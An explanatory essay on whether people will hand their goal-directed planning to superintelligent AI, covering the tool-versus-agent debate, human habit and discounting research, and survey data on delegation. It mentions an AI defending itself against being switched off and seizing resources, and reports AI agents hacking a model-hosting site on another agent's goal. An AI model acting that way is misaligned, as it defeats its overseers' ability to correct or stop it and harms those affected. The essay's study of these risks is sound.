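# Whether people will hand goal-directed thinking to superintelligent AI, and what that means for safety

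## What would it mean to hand goal-directed thinking to an AI?

People pursue goals partly by imagining what they might do, predicting what would follow, and choosing what to do. Handing goal-directed thinking to an AI means letting it do this on their behalf. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how people might prevent it, holds that this will happen on a large scale once AI thinks much better than people do. Some people will do it because they want the results, and others because they can't keep up with rivals who already have. If this argument is right, safety will depend heavily on what the AI aims at and on whether anyone can later take back the planning.

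The argument is easy to state and almost as easy to muddle, because "goal", "agent" and "delegate" all have several meanings in ordinary speech.

### The terms

*Goal-directed cognition* is thinking that compares possible actions by their expected consequences and picks one because it serves an aim. Take a shipping company whose manager must send a vessel from Rotterdam to Singapore. Through the Suez Canal the voyage earns $2 million if the canal is open and loses $1 million if a blockage holds the ship up. The long way round Africa earns $1.5 million whatever happens. If she puts the chance of a blockage at 10%, the canal is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = $1.7 million on average, and she takes the canal. Were the chance above one in six, she would go round. In general form, she picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

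EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if she takes the action, and U(*o*) is how much she values that outcome. A manager who cared most about never making a loss could accept the same forecast and still go round Africa. Better forecasting makes P more accurate, but it doesn't determine what U should be.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define the objectives and a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve them. He traces this model from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends, to the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944.

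Few real minds do such a calculation, and a looser test is often more useful. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One works out its best move from the rules, while the other looks its move up in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly but the second loses to almost anybody, so only the first looks as though it was trying to win. On this view, it makes sense to ascribe a goal to a system when knowing the goal helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Shah concedes that he has no theory to separate genuine goals from sham ones such as "pick actions that start with the letter A". Nobody seems to have supplied one since. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field,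 still presents a precise and measurable definition of "goal" as work to be done.

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among options for the one that scores best by some measure. A route planner is an optimiser. So is a program that simulates thousands of hull shapes and keeps the one with the least drag, even though it never makes decisions about a ship. Optimising overlaps with having goals, but they are not the same. As Shah points out, many people are goal-directed even though their brains contain no fixed measure to consult, and the program that favours the letter A searches without pursuing a goal.

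*Superintelligent AI* means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all kinds of thinking. Navigation software plans routes better than most drivers, but it isn't superintelligent, because it plans nothing else.

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. The word comes from economics, where an employer is the principal and the employee is the agent. In AI research, as Russell notes, an "agent" is anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it acts for somebody. *Alignment* means that an AI tries to do what its principals intend. If the company tells its AI to cut fuel costs, and the AI slows every ship until the fruit rots in the hold, it has followed the instruction without doing what the company meant. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, such as misjudging the weather, and it can still do wrong if its principals intend it, such as by helping them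 smuggle goods.

*Instrumental goals* are aims such as survival, resources and influence that help with almost any other aim. Whatever strategy the company's AI pursues, it will do better if it has cash in reserve and access to the booking accounts, and if nobody is about to switch it off. For this reason, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Such behaviour results from having goals but isn't part of the definition.

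### How the question arose

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing said that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". (Russell quotes the remark but credits it to a BBC broadcast.) Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a country that bans its machines. In the argument at issue here, machines don't need to take control because people give it to them.

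Whether people would have to hand goal-directed thinking to an AI became an active dispute in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend a research institute devoted to the dangers of AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an *agent AI*, which acts by itself. He proposed a *tool AI* instead, which gives people information or plans to act on. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky illustrated the difference with two short programs. Both calculate which action would score best on the available data. The tool then shows the user that action and the reasons for it, whereas the agent carries it out. He observed that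 nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he thought people should picture advanced AI that way by default.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he said, among other things, that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously how advanced AI should or would develop. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern moved the dispute from what engineers can build to what people will choose. He wrote that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about the route.

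*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) directly follows a post in the same series titled "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" Shah's answer was that they would by default, but that they don't have to.

### Five things to hand over

Suppose the shipping company adopts AI in stages. First it asks the AI for routes, which its staff read and then use or discard. Some years later it lets the AI charter vessels, buy fuel and reserve berths. Later still it lets the AI set strategy, including which trades to serve, which ships to buy and whom to employ. The company can hand over at least five different things during this process, and it can hand over some while keeping others, even though each stage looks like a small extension of the last.

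*Carrying out work* means sending the papers and reserving the berth. *Checking work* means comparing what happened with what should have happened. The company might well hand this over first, by having the AI audit bookings that its clerks still make. *Choosing plans* means deciding that the ship goes by Suez. *Authorising irreversible steps* means signing a contract for a new vessel, or dismissing the people who used to plan the routes. *Choosing the aims* means deciding what the work is for, such as whether profit comes before the safety of crews, or whether the company keeps serving a small island port at a loss because it always has.

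Companies and governments most like to keep the power of final approval, but it may give them less control than it seems to. If the AI chooses the plans, the director who authorises the new vessel sees one proposal and its supporting figures, but not the many alternatives the AI rejected. She can refuse the proposal, but she can hardly say what she would prefer. A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. During three years of automatic booking, the company could have cancelled any single booking, but by the end it has no staff who know how to make one.

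Aims are the easiest of the five to give away by accident. When the company asks for a route, a person sets the measure by typing "cheapest" or "fastest". But an AI asked to plan "for the long-term good of the company" has to decide how many jobs are worth how much profit before it can choose a plan. If the plans are broad enough, choosing between them means choosing aims. Aims also don't have to come from people. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and according to *Math for AI safety* their goal came from another AI agent, not from any human.

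### When advice becomes handover

An adviser leaves the decision with the person advised. *Delegation* means giving a task or decision to another party while keeping the practical power to check it and take it back. A board delegates when it hires a chief executive, because it can read the accounts, question her about them, dismiss her, and find a replacement with similar abilities. *Handover* is the gradual transfer of planning and decision-making to AI, up to the point where people cannot in practice take it back. The shipping company's board may keep every legal right to switch the AI off, but that right gives it little practical control if using it would leave the fleet idle within a day and the company bankrupt within a month.

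A company can hand over its goal-directed thinking even if it only ever takes advice from an AI. The tool, one of Karnofsky's two programs, calculates the best action and displays it. If a manager does whatever the display recommends, the tool and the manager together run the agent's program. The ships go where they would have gone if the AI had booked them itself, only a few minutes later.

The manager's record of agreement can't show whether she has handed over the choice of plans. She may have agreed with the AI ten thousand times because it was right each time, and would have objected had it been wrong. One way to find out is to slip in a bad recommendation, such as a route through a strait closed by ice. If she stops the ship, she has been treating the AI's recommendations as advice all along. If she lets it sail, her approval had no effect on which plan was chosen, even on the days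 when the advice was good. Someone who would accept any recommendation has given up the choice of plans, even if she is still called the decision-maker.

The manager could hand route planning to the AI without ever deciding to. Gwern remarks that the more users trust a tool AI, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Checking takes time and finds no errors while the AI is good, so the manager checks every route at first, then only the odd-looking ones, then none. Her skill fades with disuse, the company does not replace the colleague who could have given a second opinion, and customers come to expect a quotation in seconds. The board minutes would show only that the company renewed a software licence, but by then it would have lost the ability to take route planning back.

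### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

(1) People are partly goal-directed: they have aims, and they pursue them partly by planning.

(2) Their thinking is slow and unstable, and a superintelligent AI would plan better.

(3a) So they will want it to plan for them.

(3b) Or, whether they want it or not, competition will penalise those who refuse.

(4) What plans for them will itself pursue goals.

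Therefore safety depends on what those goals are and on the terms of the handover.

Most older arguments about dangerous AI start with the AI itself. The version Shah examined, which he called the misspecified goal argument, assumes an AI that makes long-term plans and concludes that it will work against people if its goals are even slightly wrong. It doesn't explain why anyone would build such an AI or put it in charge. The argument above tries to explain this by starting with people. The closest earlier version may be the first comment under Shah's post, which argued roughly as follows. Some humans are goal-directed some of the time, and artificial agents could probably be better at achieving goals. Some people will be very tempted to build such agents for their own ends, and the most obvious defence for everyone else is to build their own. If nobody knows by then how to specify the goals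 correctly, and nobody has found another way to stop or resist such agents, the wrong goals will determine the future. The commenter had looked briefly for a good citation and found none.

The comment treats temptation and competition as one process, in which some people give in and the others must follow. Premises 3a and 3b are better kept separate, because either is enough to support the same conclusion. Desire (3a) can lead people to hand over their planning even when they have no rivals. It applies to a monopoly, or to a widow planning her retirement, as long as the AI serves her aims better than she can and she sees that it does. Competition (3b) requires hardly any desire. One willing shipping line is enough if its AI wins the contracts and the other lines must match it or close. Evidence that most people dislike the idea of an AI planning for them would therefore weaken 3a but not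 3b, while a treaty that removed competitive pressure would weaken only 3b.

The two routes are not independent, because both depend on premise 2. If a superintelligent AI would not plan better than people do, or not in ways that people notice and markets reward, then people would have little reason to want it and no reason to fear a rival who has it. So someone who gives each route an even chance can't put the chance that at least one holds at three in four, as they could if the routes were independent.

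The worry that the planner is pursuing goals of its own depends on premise 4. Without that premise, planning might still pass to AI, and the terms of the handover would still matter, because a company that cannot take its planning back is in trouble whether or not the software has goals. The conclusion identifies where safety would come from, and it is compatible with a handover that goes well.

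## Are people goal-directed, and how slow and unstable is their thinking?

Psychology and neuroscience offer evidence on the argument's first two premises, that people are partly goal-directed and that their thinking is slow and unstable.

### Goals and habits

Someone who flicks the light switch on entering a room during a power cut is acting from *habit*, which means a familiar situation sets off a practised response without any thought of its result. On most days habit looks the same as goal-directed behaviour, because the light comes on either way. To tell the two apart, psychologists make the result worthless and see whether the behaviour stops.

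*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes how this experiment, called outcome devaluation, works with rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, without the lever, the experimenter gives it pellets along with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, and it comes to loathe the pellets. Finally, the rat gets the lever again, but pressing delivers nothing, so it can't learn during the test that the lever leads to pellets it now dislikes. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days. If the first rat presses less than the controls, it must have connected the lever with the pellets and the pellets with being sick. If it presses just as much, even though it would refuse a pellet, it is pressing out of habit.

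Rats with a little training press less, and rats with a lot of training often carry on. But practice alone doesn't make a habit. In one common procedure, about 360 rewarded presses are enough. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and those rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards. They had earned a pellet in only half the tones. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit formed. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it does once the result becomes predictable. However, when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, habits formed with both reward patterns. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual rat goal-directed again.

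Researchers have struggled to produce the same shift in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reported five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to make people more habitual through repetition. In later studies, many participants kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, even after only one day's training, and some researchers concluded that the task creates habits very fast. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. They therefore used money instead, and made a response that had earned money start to lose it. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one, and most students behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who kept pressing were more likely not to have realized that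 they were now losing money. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had no more success with the other standard test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it.

People often act from habit, though a student with nothing else to think about can overrule one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that people who look goal-directed when they have time to prepare fall back on the practised response when an experimenter makes them hurry. Ordinary life also offers more familiar situations than a laboratory does. For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked people at intervals during the day what they were doing, a method called ecological momentary assessment. According to a University of Surrey press release, *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not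 choice, finds new study* (2025), habit set off two-thirds of behaviours, and 46% of all behaviours were both habitual and in line with what the person intended. By subtraction, about a fifth were habitual without matching an intention. These are people's own reports, and people may well credit themselves with intentions they didn't have.

Even so, most of these habits seem to serve goals rather than replace them. A commuter who once compared three routes and now drives one of them without thinking still wants to get to work, and she has stopped comparing because she already knows which route to take. Premise 1 requires only that people be partly goal-directed, which is easily consistent with this evidence.

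### How far ahead people plan

People can plan, but they examine possible futures one at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of chess, where even grandmasters follow one candidate move several moves deep and judge the resulting position before considering the next. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences, which would take more than nine days at one per second. Players have to ignore nearly all of them, and much of their skill lies in choosing which to ignore. How far ahead a player can plan therefore depends on the position, and is much further when the replies are forced than when there are many sensible moves.

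Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, sets another limit. By common estimates it holds only about four unrelated items. A manager who compares three suppliers on price, speed and reliability has nine facts to keep in mind, so she writes them down. With paper, calendars and colleagues, people can plan much further ahead than any of them could alone. A shipping company, for example, may order vessels ten years in advance although none of its staff could keep the whole plan in their head. For a fair comparison, premise 2 should therefore compare a superintelligent AI with an organisation, including its records and software, rather than with one unaided person.

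People also limit which goals they consider. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that it can make sense to pick a goal by a simple rule of thumb and save careful planning for carrying it out. People would then think most thoroughly about how to reach a goal they chose quickly.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, where a *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a fast typist copying English text at 120 words a minute, with five letters a word, makes ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so her rate is about 10 bits per second. When she types random letters, which each carry more information, she slows down sharply.

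To check whether her fingers slow her down, Zheng and Meister turn to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, because they study the cube before making most of their movements. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder memorised his in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

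The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. It excludes how hard the typist hits a key, because that doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that when someone turns a face of the cube, the figure includes the choice of face but not the grip, muscular coordination and corrections by touch that carry it out. Jiang adds that the existing estimates all come from behaviour through a natural body, so they could miss a faster internal stream of plans. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

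Zheng and Meister answer one objection based on unconscious processing, that people absorb a great deal of detail without noticing. They point to kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the example is about what an animal learns from seeing, so it does little to answer Sauerbrei's point about walking.

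The figure also doesn't measure how good a decision is. A general who chooses between attacking and waiting settles one bit, even if she has thought about it for a month and a war depends on it. Similarly, a machine that writes a thousand times faster doesn't necessarily plan a thousand times better. Human slowness doesn't imply that machines will excel at every task people now do, which Zheng and Meister predict simply because computing power keeps doubling. People's restriction to one line of thought at a time does support premise 2, because a computer can examine many at once. Speed alone is also an advantage where events move fast. Zheng and Meister report that organisers of tournaments in the video game StarCraft let machines play people only after slowing the machines to a rate of action that people can sustain. Outside tournaments, competitors have no duty to slow down, and human speed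 may become a bottleneck.

### Preferences that reverse

Instability is a separate problem from slowness. Even a person with unlimited time to think may want one thing today and another next month. The best-studied case is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and gently after that. A standard formula is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a reward is worth to a person now, A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, and k measures how impatient she is. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, which would make her very impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. She can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $100 is worth $100 to her now and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = $91.70, so she takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/7 = $14.30 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = $15.30, so she prefers to wait for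 the $110. Her preference switches when the $100 is five days away, because both rewards are then worth $50 to her.

Impatience alone wouldn't produce this switch. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same fraction, delaying both rewards equally would reduce their values by the same proportion, and she would still prefer the same one.

A trader could make money from her. Say she is due $100 in 30 days. Today she will pay 50 cents to exchange it for $110 in 31 days, since the exchange is worth about 99 cents to her. Thirty days later she will pay $5 to change back, because $100 now is worth $8.33 more to her than $110 tomorrow. She ends up with her original $100, less $5.50 in fees, even though each trade looked good to her when she made it.

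Anybody who plans for her has a similar problem. An AI should wait for the $110 if it asks her on day 0, but take the $100 if it asks on day 30. It can't satisfy both preferences, and if it can choose when to ask, it can determine which answer she gives.

### Stubborn goals and drifting ones

People partly protect themselves from such reversals by refusing to reconsider. They stay in a queue when the next one is moving faster, or finish a race with a bad injury. The sunk-cost fallacy, persisting because of what one has already spent, may not fully explain this, because people also stick with goals they have not yet invested in. In an experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, adults and children chose between two goals before learning what each would require, and they tended to keep their first choice after they found out.

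Holton and colleagues think this stubbornness can be useful. For example, someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne then need only think about pasta and mince, and her housemate can buy the ingredients without worrying that she will change her mind. She is also less likely to notice the takeaway on her way home, which would have become more tempting as she approached it. The goal itself can also motivate people, as when a child spends half an hour building a tower of bricks and happily knocks it over once it is finished. Stubborn people can still notice problems with their goal. In one of the group's studies, people pursuing a goal increasingly ignored good news about the alternatives but kept noticing bad news about the goal they had chosen.

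In laboratory tasks, people who persist in this way usually earn less than they would by switching. Persistence might still be useful outside the laboratory, because switching has drawbacks that those tasks leave out, such as the effort of rethinking and the damage to a reputation for reliability. Nobody has yet measured whether, over a lifetime, avoiding these drawbacks makes up for what people lose by persisting.

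When a goal becomes motivating in itself, people can keep pursuing it after their reasons for adopting it no longer apply. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which someone joins a game for company and exercise but wants to win once it starts. He may still want to win when he is exhausted and his friends have stopped enjoying themselves. The same thing can happen over decades in a career. A doctor who means to work among the poor might first take a hospital post to learn her trade, then seek promotion, and at fifty care mainly about running the department. If her younger self would have been dismayed, this is *value drift*, a change in her values that she would not have endorsed beforehand. The change would be closer to learning if she gave up her original plan because she found that other doctors were serving the poor better than she could, since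 her younger self might have approved of that. Some people might want an AI to guard them against value drift, but from outside it can be hard to distinguish from learning.

### Do people have goals at all?

A more radical view holds that goals are mostly stories people tell when asked to explain their behaviour. People copy those around them, repeat what has worked, and act as they think a person in their position should. A school-leaver who applies to university could say that she wants a good career, but she may never have compared university with anything else. She applies because her friends are applying and her parents expect it. On this view, much of her behaviour looks purposeful because customs that helped people prosper gained prestige and others imitated them, so she inherits useful behaviour from her culture without having planned it. This implies that we should predict what people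 will do from their tendencies instead of their aims.

Introspection provides some support for this view, since few people who watch themselves closely find that they are comparing distant consequences. But introspection is unreliable evidence for or against it. People have little access to how they catch a ball, and they may have just as little to how they choose a career. The devaluation experiments are better evidence because they don't rely on what subjects say about themselves. A rat stops pressing a lever for food that has made it sick, so something in the rat represents the result of pressing and responds to its value. The same is true of students who stop pressing a key that loses them money.

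These experiments, however, concern rewards that arrive within seconds or at the end of a session. They don't show whether people are guided by consequences ten years away, which is where the radical view is most plausible. A devaluation test for the school-leaver would be whether she still applied for a degree if degrees stopped improving anyone's prospects. If she changed her mind as soon as she learned of it, she was pursuing a career. But her generation might keep applying for years because it was the respectable thing to do, in which case their stated goal had little influence on their choice. Most real cases probably fall in between. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes laboratory behaviour in a similar way, placing responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

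This matters because an AI that plans for someone needs a goal to plan towards. A widow might ask an AI to manage her retirement. She says she wants to travel, but she spends every fine day in her garden, and when her daughter visits she says that family matters most. The AI could plan from what she says, what she does, or what she would say after long reflection, and it would arrive at a different retirement in each case. She has handed over less than someone with a clear goal would, because she had no settled goal to give, but the AI has more freedom to decide what her life will be like. If it books a cruise and she enjoys it, her enjoyment will seem to confirm that she wanted to travel all along. If it had bought her a greenhouse instead, her enjoyment of that might have seemed to confirm that she wanted to garden.

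So if the radical view is largely right, it weakens premise 1 without making people any safer. People with few firm goals might be slow to seek out an AI planner, but they would also be slow to notice one steering them.

### What slow thinking is good for

Premise 2 treats slowness and inconsistency as faults, and they usually are when people are choosing how to reach a goal. A chess player who overlooks a winning move because she ran out of time has gained nothing from being slow. Choosing which goals to pursue is different, because people often find out what they want by trying things and being surprised. A preference that looks inconsistent from one year to the next may therefore reflect something they learned. Someone who plans for years to emigrate and backs out in the last week may have given in to a passing fear, or she may have pictured the life vividly for the first time. The discounting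 formula describes the reversal equally well in either case, so it can't be used to determine which of her two preferences was mistaken.

Bouton's rat experiments suggest one way better planning might interfere with such learning. The rats acted out of habit when the reward arrived reliably, and unexpected rewards could make them attend to the goal again. If people work similarly, which is a large extrapolation from rats, an AI whose plans nearly always succeeded would remove many of the surprises that make people ask whether they still want what they are getting. For example, a family reconsiders how it spends its summers after a failed holiday, but may not after twenty pleasant ones in a row.

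Faster thinking doesn't guarantee steadier preferences either. The language models of 2026 can draft and compare plans much faster than any person, but a model may still choose a different option if someone reorders the choices or rewords the question. A trader could exploit such a model as he exploited the impatient woman, thousands of times an hour. A superintelligent AI might be more consistent, since inconsistency wastes resources, but premise 2 doesn't strictly require that. The AI could still plan better than people if its preferences were unstable, because it could forecast more accurately and consider more options. To plan with perfect consistency for a person who wants different things on different days, it would have to decide which of her wishes to overrule.

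## Would people want an AI to plan for them?

Premise 3a is that people might give their planning to a superintelligent AI even if they had no rivals, because they wanted what it could get for them. How plausible this is depends on what they would be giving up, since wanting an AI to book a flight is very different from wanting it to decide where they should live.

### Why people might want it

Shah's reasons for expecting people to build goal-directed AI are mainly economic. People have goals and build AI to help reach them. A person could use information from the AI and make the decisions herself, but if it is far more intelligent than she is, she will probably do best to leave most or all of the decisions to it.

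Suppose the shipping company's manager disagrees with the AI about 100 routes in a year, and the AI is right about 90 of them. If she overrules it every time, she picks the worse route 90 times. If the mistakes are all about equally bad, she should overrule it only if she can tell her good objections from her bad ones. That will get harder as the AI improves, because the mistakes a person can easily spot will probably be among the first to disappear. But she may still know better than the AI what she wants, so the argument for deferring to it is stronger for choosing routes than for choosing the company's goals.

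Gwern argues that people want results, and put up with advice only until something can deliver those results directly. Someone looking for an old photograph wants that photograph, and doesn't care how well the software classifies images in general. An investor wants profits rather than tips about shares. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the move to AI that acts, but he expects people to prefer it unless it is considerably worse than AI that only advises.

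In these examples, the person already knows what result she wants. A driver who would like to be in Lisbon without driving there wants to hand over only the route and the steering, and Gwern is surely right that many people would want to. But someone who asks for "a good retirement" hasn't decided what that would be, so she would also be handing over some of her aims, whether or not she wants to.

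People's willingness should also depend on how dangerous they think the AI is. Shah points out that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. Suppose an AI would earn a company worth $200 million an extra $1 million a year, but has a 1% chance each year of ruining it. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so the owners should refuse. If they believed the chance was 0.1%, they would expect to lose only $200,000 a year and would accept. Shah hopes that evidence of danger will persuade people to choose safer designs, but he recognises that they may underestimate the risk, which could lead them to accept an AI they would otherwise refuse.

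### Distrust of oneself and of others

Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on digital money, suggested further motives in his discussions with Shah. One is fear of value drift. The founder of a charity that pays for eye operations may worry that in twenty years she will care more about its prestige than about its patients. An AI could keep pursuing her original aim even if her values changed or somebody corrupted or manipulated her. Another motive is cooperation. Two countries that share a river might each suspect the other of taking too much water, and both might prefer an AI to run the dams if they could verify that its goal combined their interests fairly. People may also distrust whoever would otherwise be in charge. A pensioner whose savings are already managed by someone she has never met may prefer an AI if she can inspect its values but not the manager's.

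People who only want a good result lose little by keeping a veto, but Dai's motives are often reasons to give it up. An AI can't protect the founder's aim from her older self if her older self can switch it off, and the two countries gain little if either can take back its dams in the first dry summer. People with these motives would want a handover that was full and included the aims. They would also need to know what the AI's goal was, which nobody can yet reliably verify.

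Dai presented these as advantages of goal-directed AI over designs that keep people involved in decisions. Shah replied that the goal still has to come from people, because an AI that got its goal from anywhere else would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He asked why the goal wouldn't then have all the faults of the people who chose it. If the founder's values have drifted by the time she writes down the charity's aim, the AI will preserve the wrong aim.

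Dai answered that the goal could come from *idealised* humans, roughly people with much more time to think and nobody manipulating them. It could also come from a general method for solving philosophical problems, or from a list of values that people write by hand. Shah thought most of this was possible without a goal-directed AI. Real people could defer to their idealised selves if they thought it wise, and they could tell a different kind of AI to follow the philosophical method. A written list would help only if people are better at stating their values than at living by them, which he thought was true in some settings but not others.

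Dai conceded the point about the philosophical method but not the one about deferring. People might be corrupted before any AI can work out what their idealised selves would want, and corrupted people might no longer choose to defer. An AI that already aimed to defer to those idealised selves would still do so. Shah agreed that such an AI could solve the problem, and that it was unclear whether any other kind could.

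This leaves a reason to hand over aims, but only for people who fear their own corruption more than they fear giving the AI a slightly wrong aim. They would have to commit before they could see what their idealised selves wanted. Overall, Dai thought goal-directed AI and the alternatives were about equally unpromising.

### Reasons to keep planning

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but people still play chess. They play because they enjoy working out the moves, and if a program did that for them, they would have nothing to do. Gardening, cooking and bringing up children are partly like this too.

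But enjoying an activity won't always outweigh a better result. Suppose a cook values her own dinner at 10 and the evening she spends making it at 5, while a dinner that an AI planned and made would be worth 12. She'll cook unless the AI's dinner is worth more than 15, and there's a limit to how good a dinner can be. But if she is seriously ill and an AI can choose a treatment that doubles her chance of surviving, any satisfaction she gets from choosing her own treatment is tiny by comparison. So as AI improves, people's enjoyment of doing things themselves is much more likely to keep them doing their hobbies than making their most important decisions.

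AI could also make people want to hand over less, because people sometimes want things done for them only to avoid the effort of learning to do them. Someone who would love to play the piano may just listen to recordings because learning takes years. If an AI could teach her in a month, she might prefer to play.

People also want to shape their own lives. A novelist would hardly be satisfied if an AI wrote a better novel than hers and put her name on it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes some research that supports this. People who published text that an AI had ghostwritten felt less ownership of it, and young professionals felt they had accomplished less when ChatGPT removed the challenge from their work. But people can shape their lives without planning every part of them. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut still shapes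 her own life, though she would do so less if the surgeon also decided whether she should spend her remaining years working or travelling. Choosing to hand over such decisions can also be a way of shaping one's life, but a woman who does so irrevocably at thirty is also choosing for the person she will be at sixty.

People also can't hand over aims they haven't worked out. The widow planning her retirement could ask the AI to work out her aims for her, and for some questions this makes sense. If she wonders whether fish feel pain, a superintelligent AI might be able to find an answer that she couldn't, and she might gladly accept it if she could tell it was right. But when the question is whether to move in with her daughter, there may be no fact about what she wants until she decides, so the AI would have to supply an aim rather than discover hers. She might still want it to plan for her.

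### Do people take advice from machines?

Psychologists first studied the smaller question of whether people would accept advice from an algorithm. Wheeler and colleagues summarise the main results. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it did better than humans. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person.

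The kind of task explains much of the conflict. In 2019, Noah Castelo and two colleagues found that people relied on algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective. The same year, Chiara Longoni and two colleagues found that people resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them. If this fear drives the resistance, a superintelligent AI might overcome some of it, since a patient could see that the AI knew her case better than her doctor did. People would also have fewer reasons to turn against an AI that rarely made visible mistakes.

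In these experiments, though, people who took the advice still made the decision themselves. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues asked American workers about AI that carries out work, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. In another 2025 study, Gaole He and two colleagues had 248 people use an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying online. Their trust in the agent and their results with it depended partly on the quality of its plan and on how much they took part in carrying it out.

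### What people say they would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from finding recipes and booking travel to suggesting diagnoses and supporting someone in emotional distress. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

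| How much of the task the AI should do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

On a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), these answers average about 2.1, close to "a moderate amount". Travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, with 31.8% answering "none". Opinion on personal finance was divided, with 18.7% wanting no AI involvement and 17.0% wanting the AI to do everything.

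How much work an AI does is a separate matter from who is in charge. Wheeler and colleagues asked people to rate, on five-point scales, how much they and the AI needed to collaborate and how much they wanted the AI to take the lead. The average ratings were 3.24 for collaboration and 2.65 for AI leadership. People who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more of the task, but those who saw more need for collaboration didn't want it to do noticeably less, after accounting for other factors. So it seems that people can want an AI to do most of a job and still want to be involved.

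The survey had no rating question about who should have the final say, so the evidence on this comes from people's written answers about how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI doing the work itself, and 25.6% described both. One person wanted an AI to act autonomously as long as they could "approve and review major changes". From answers like this, Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep authority over important decisions.

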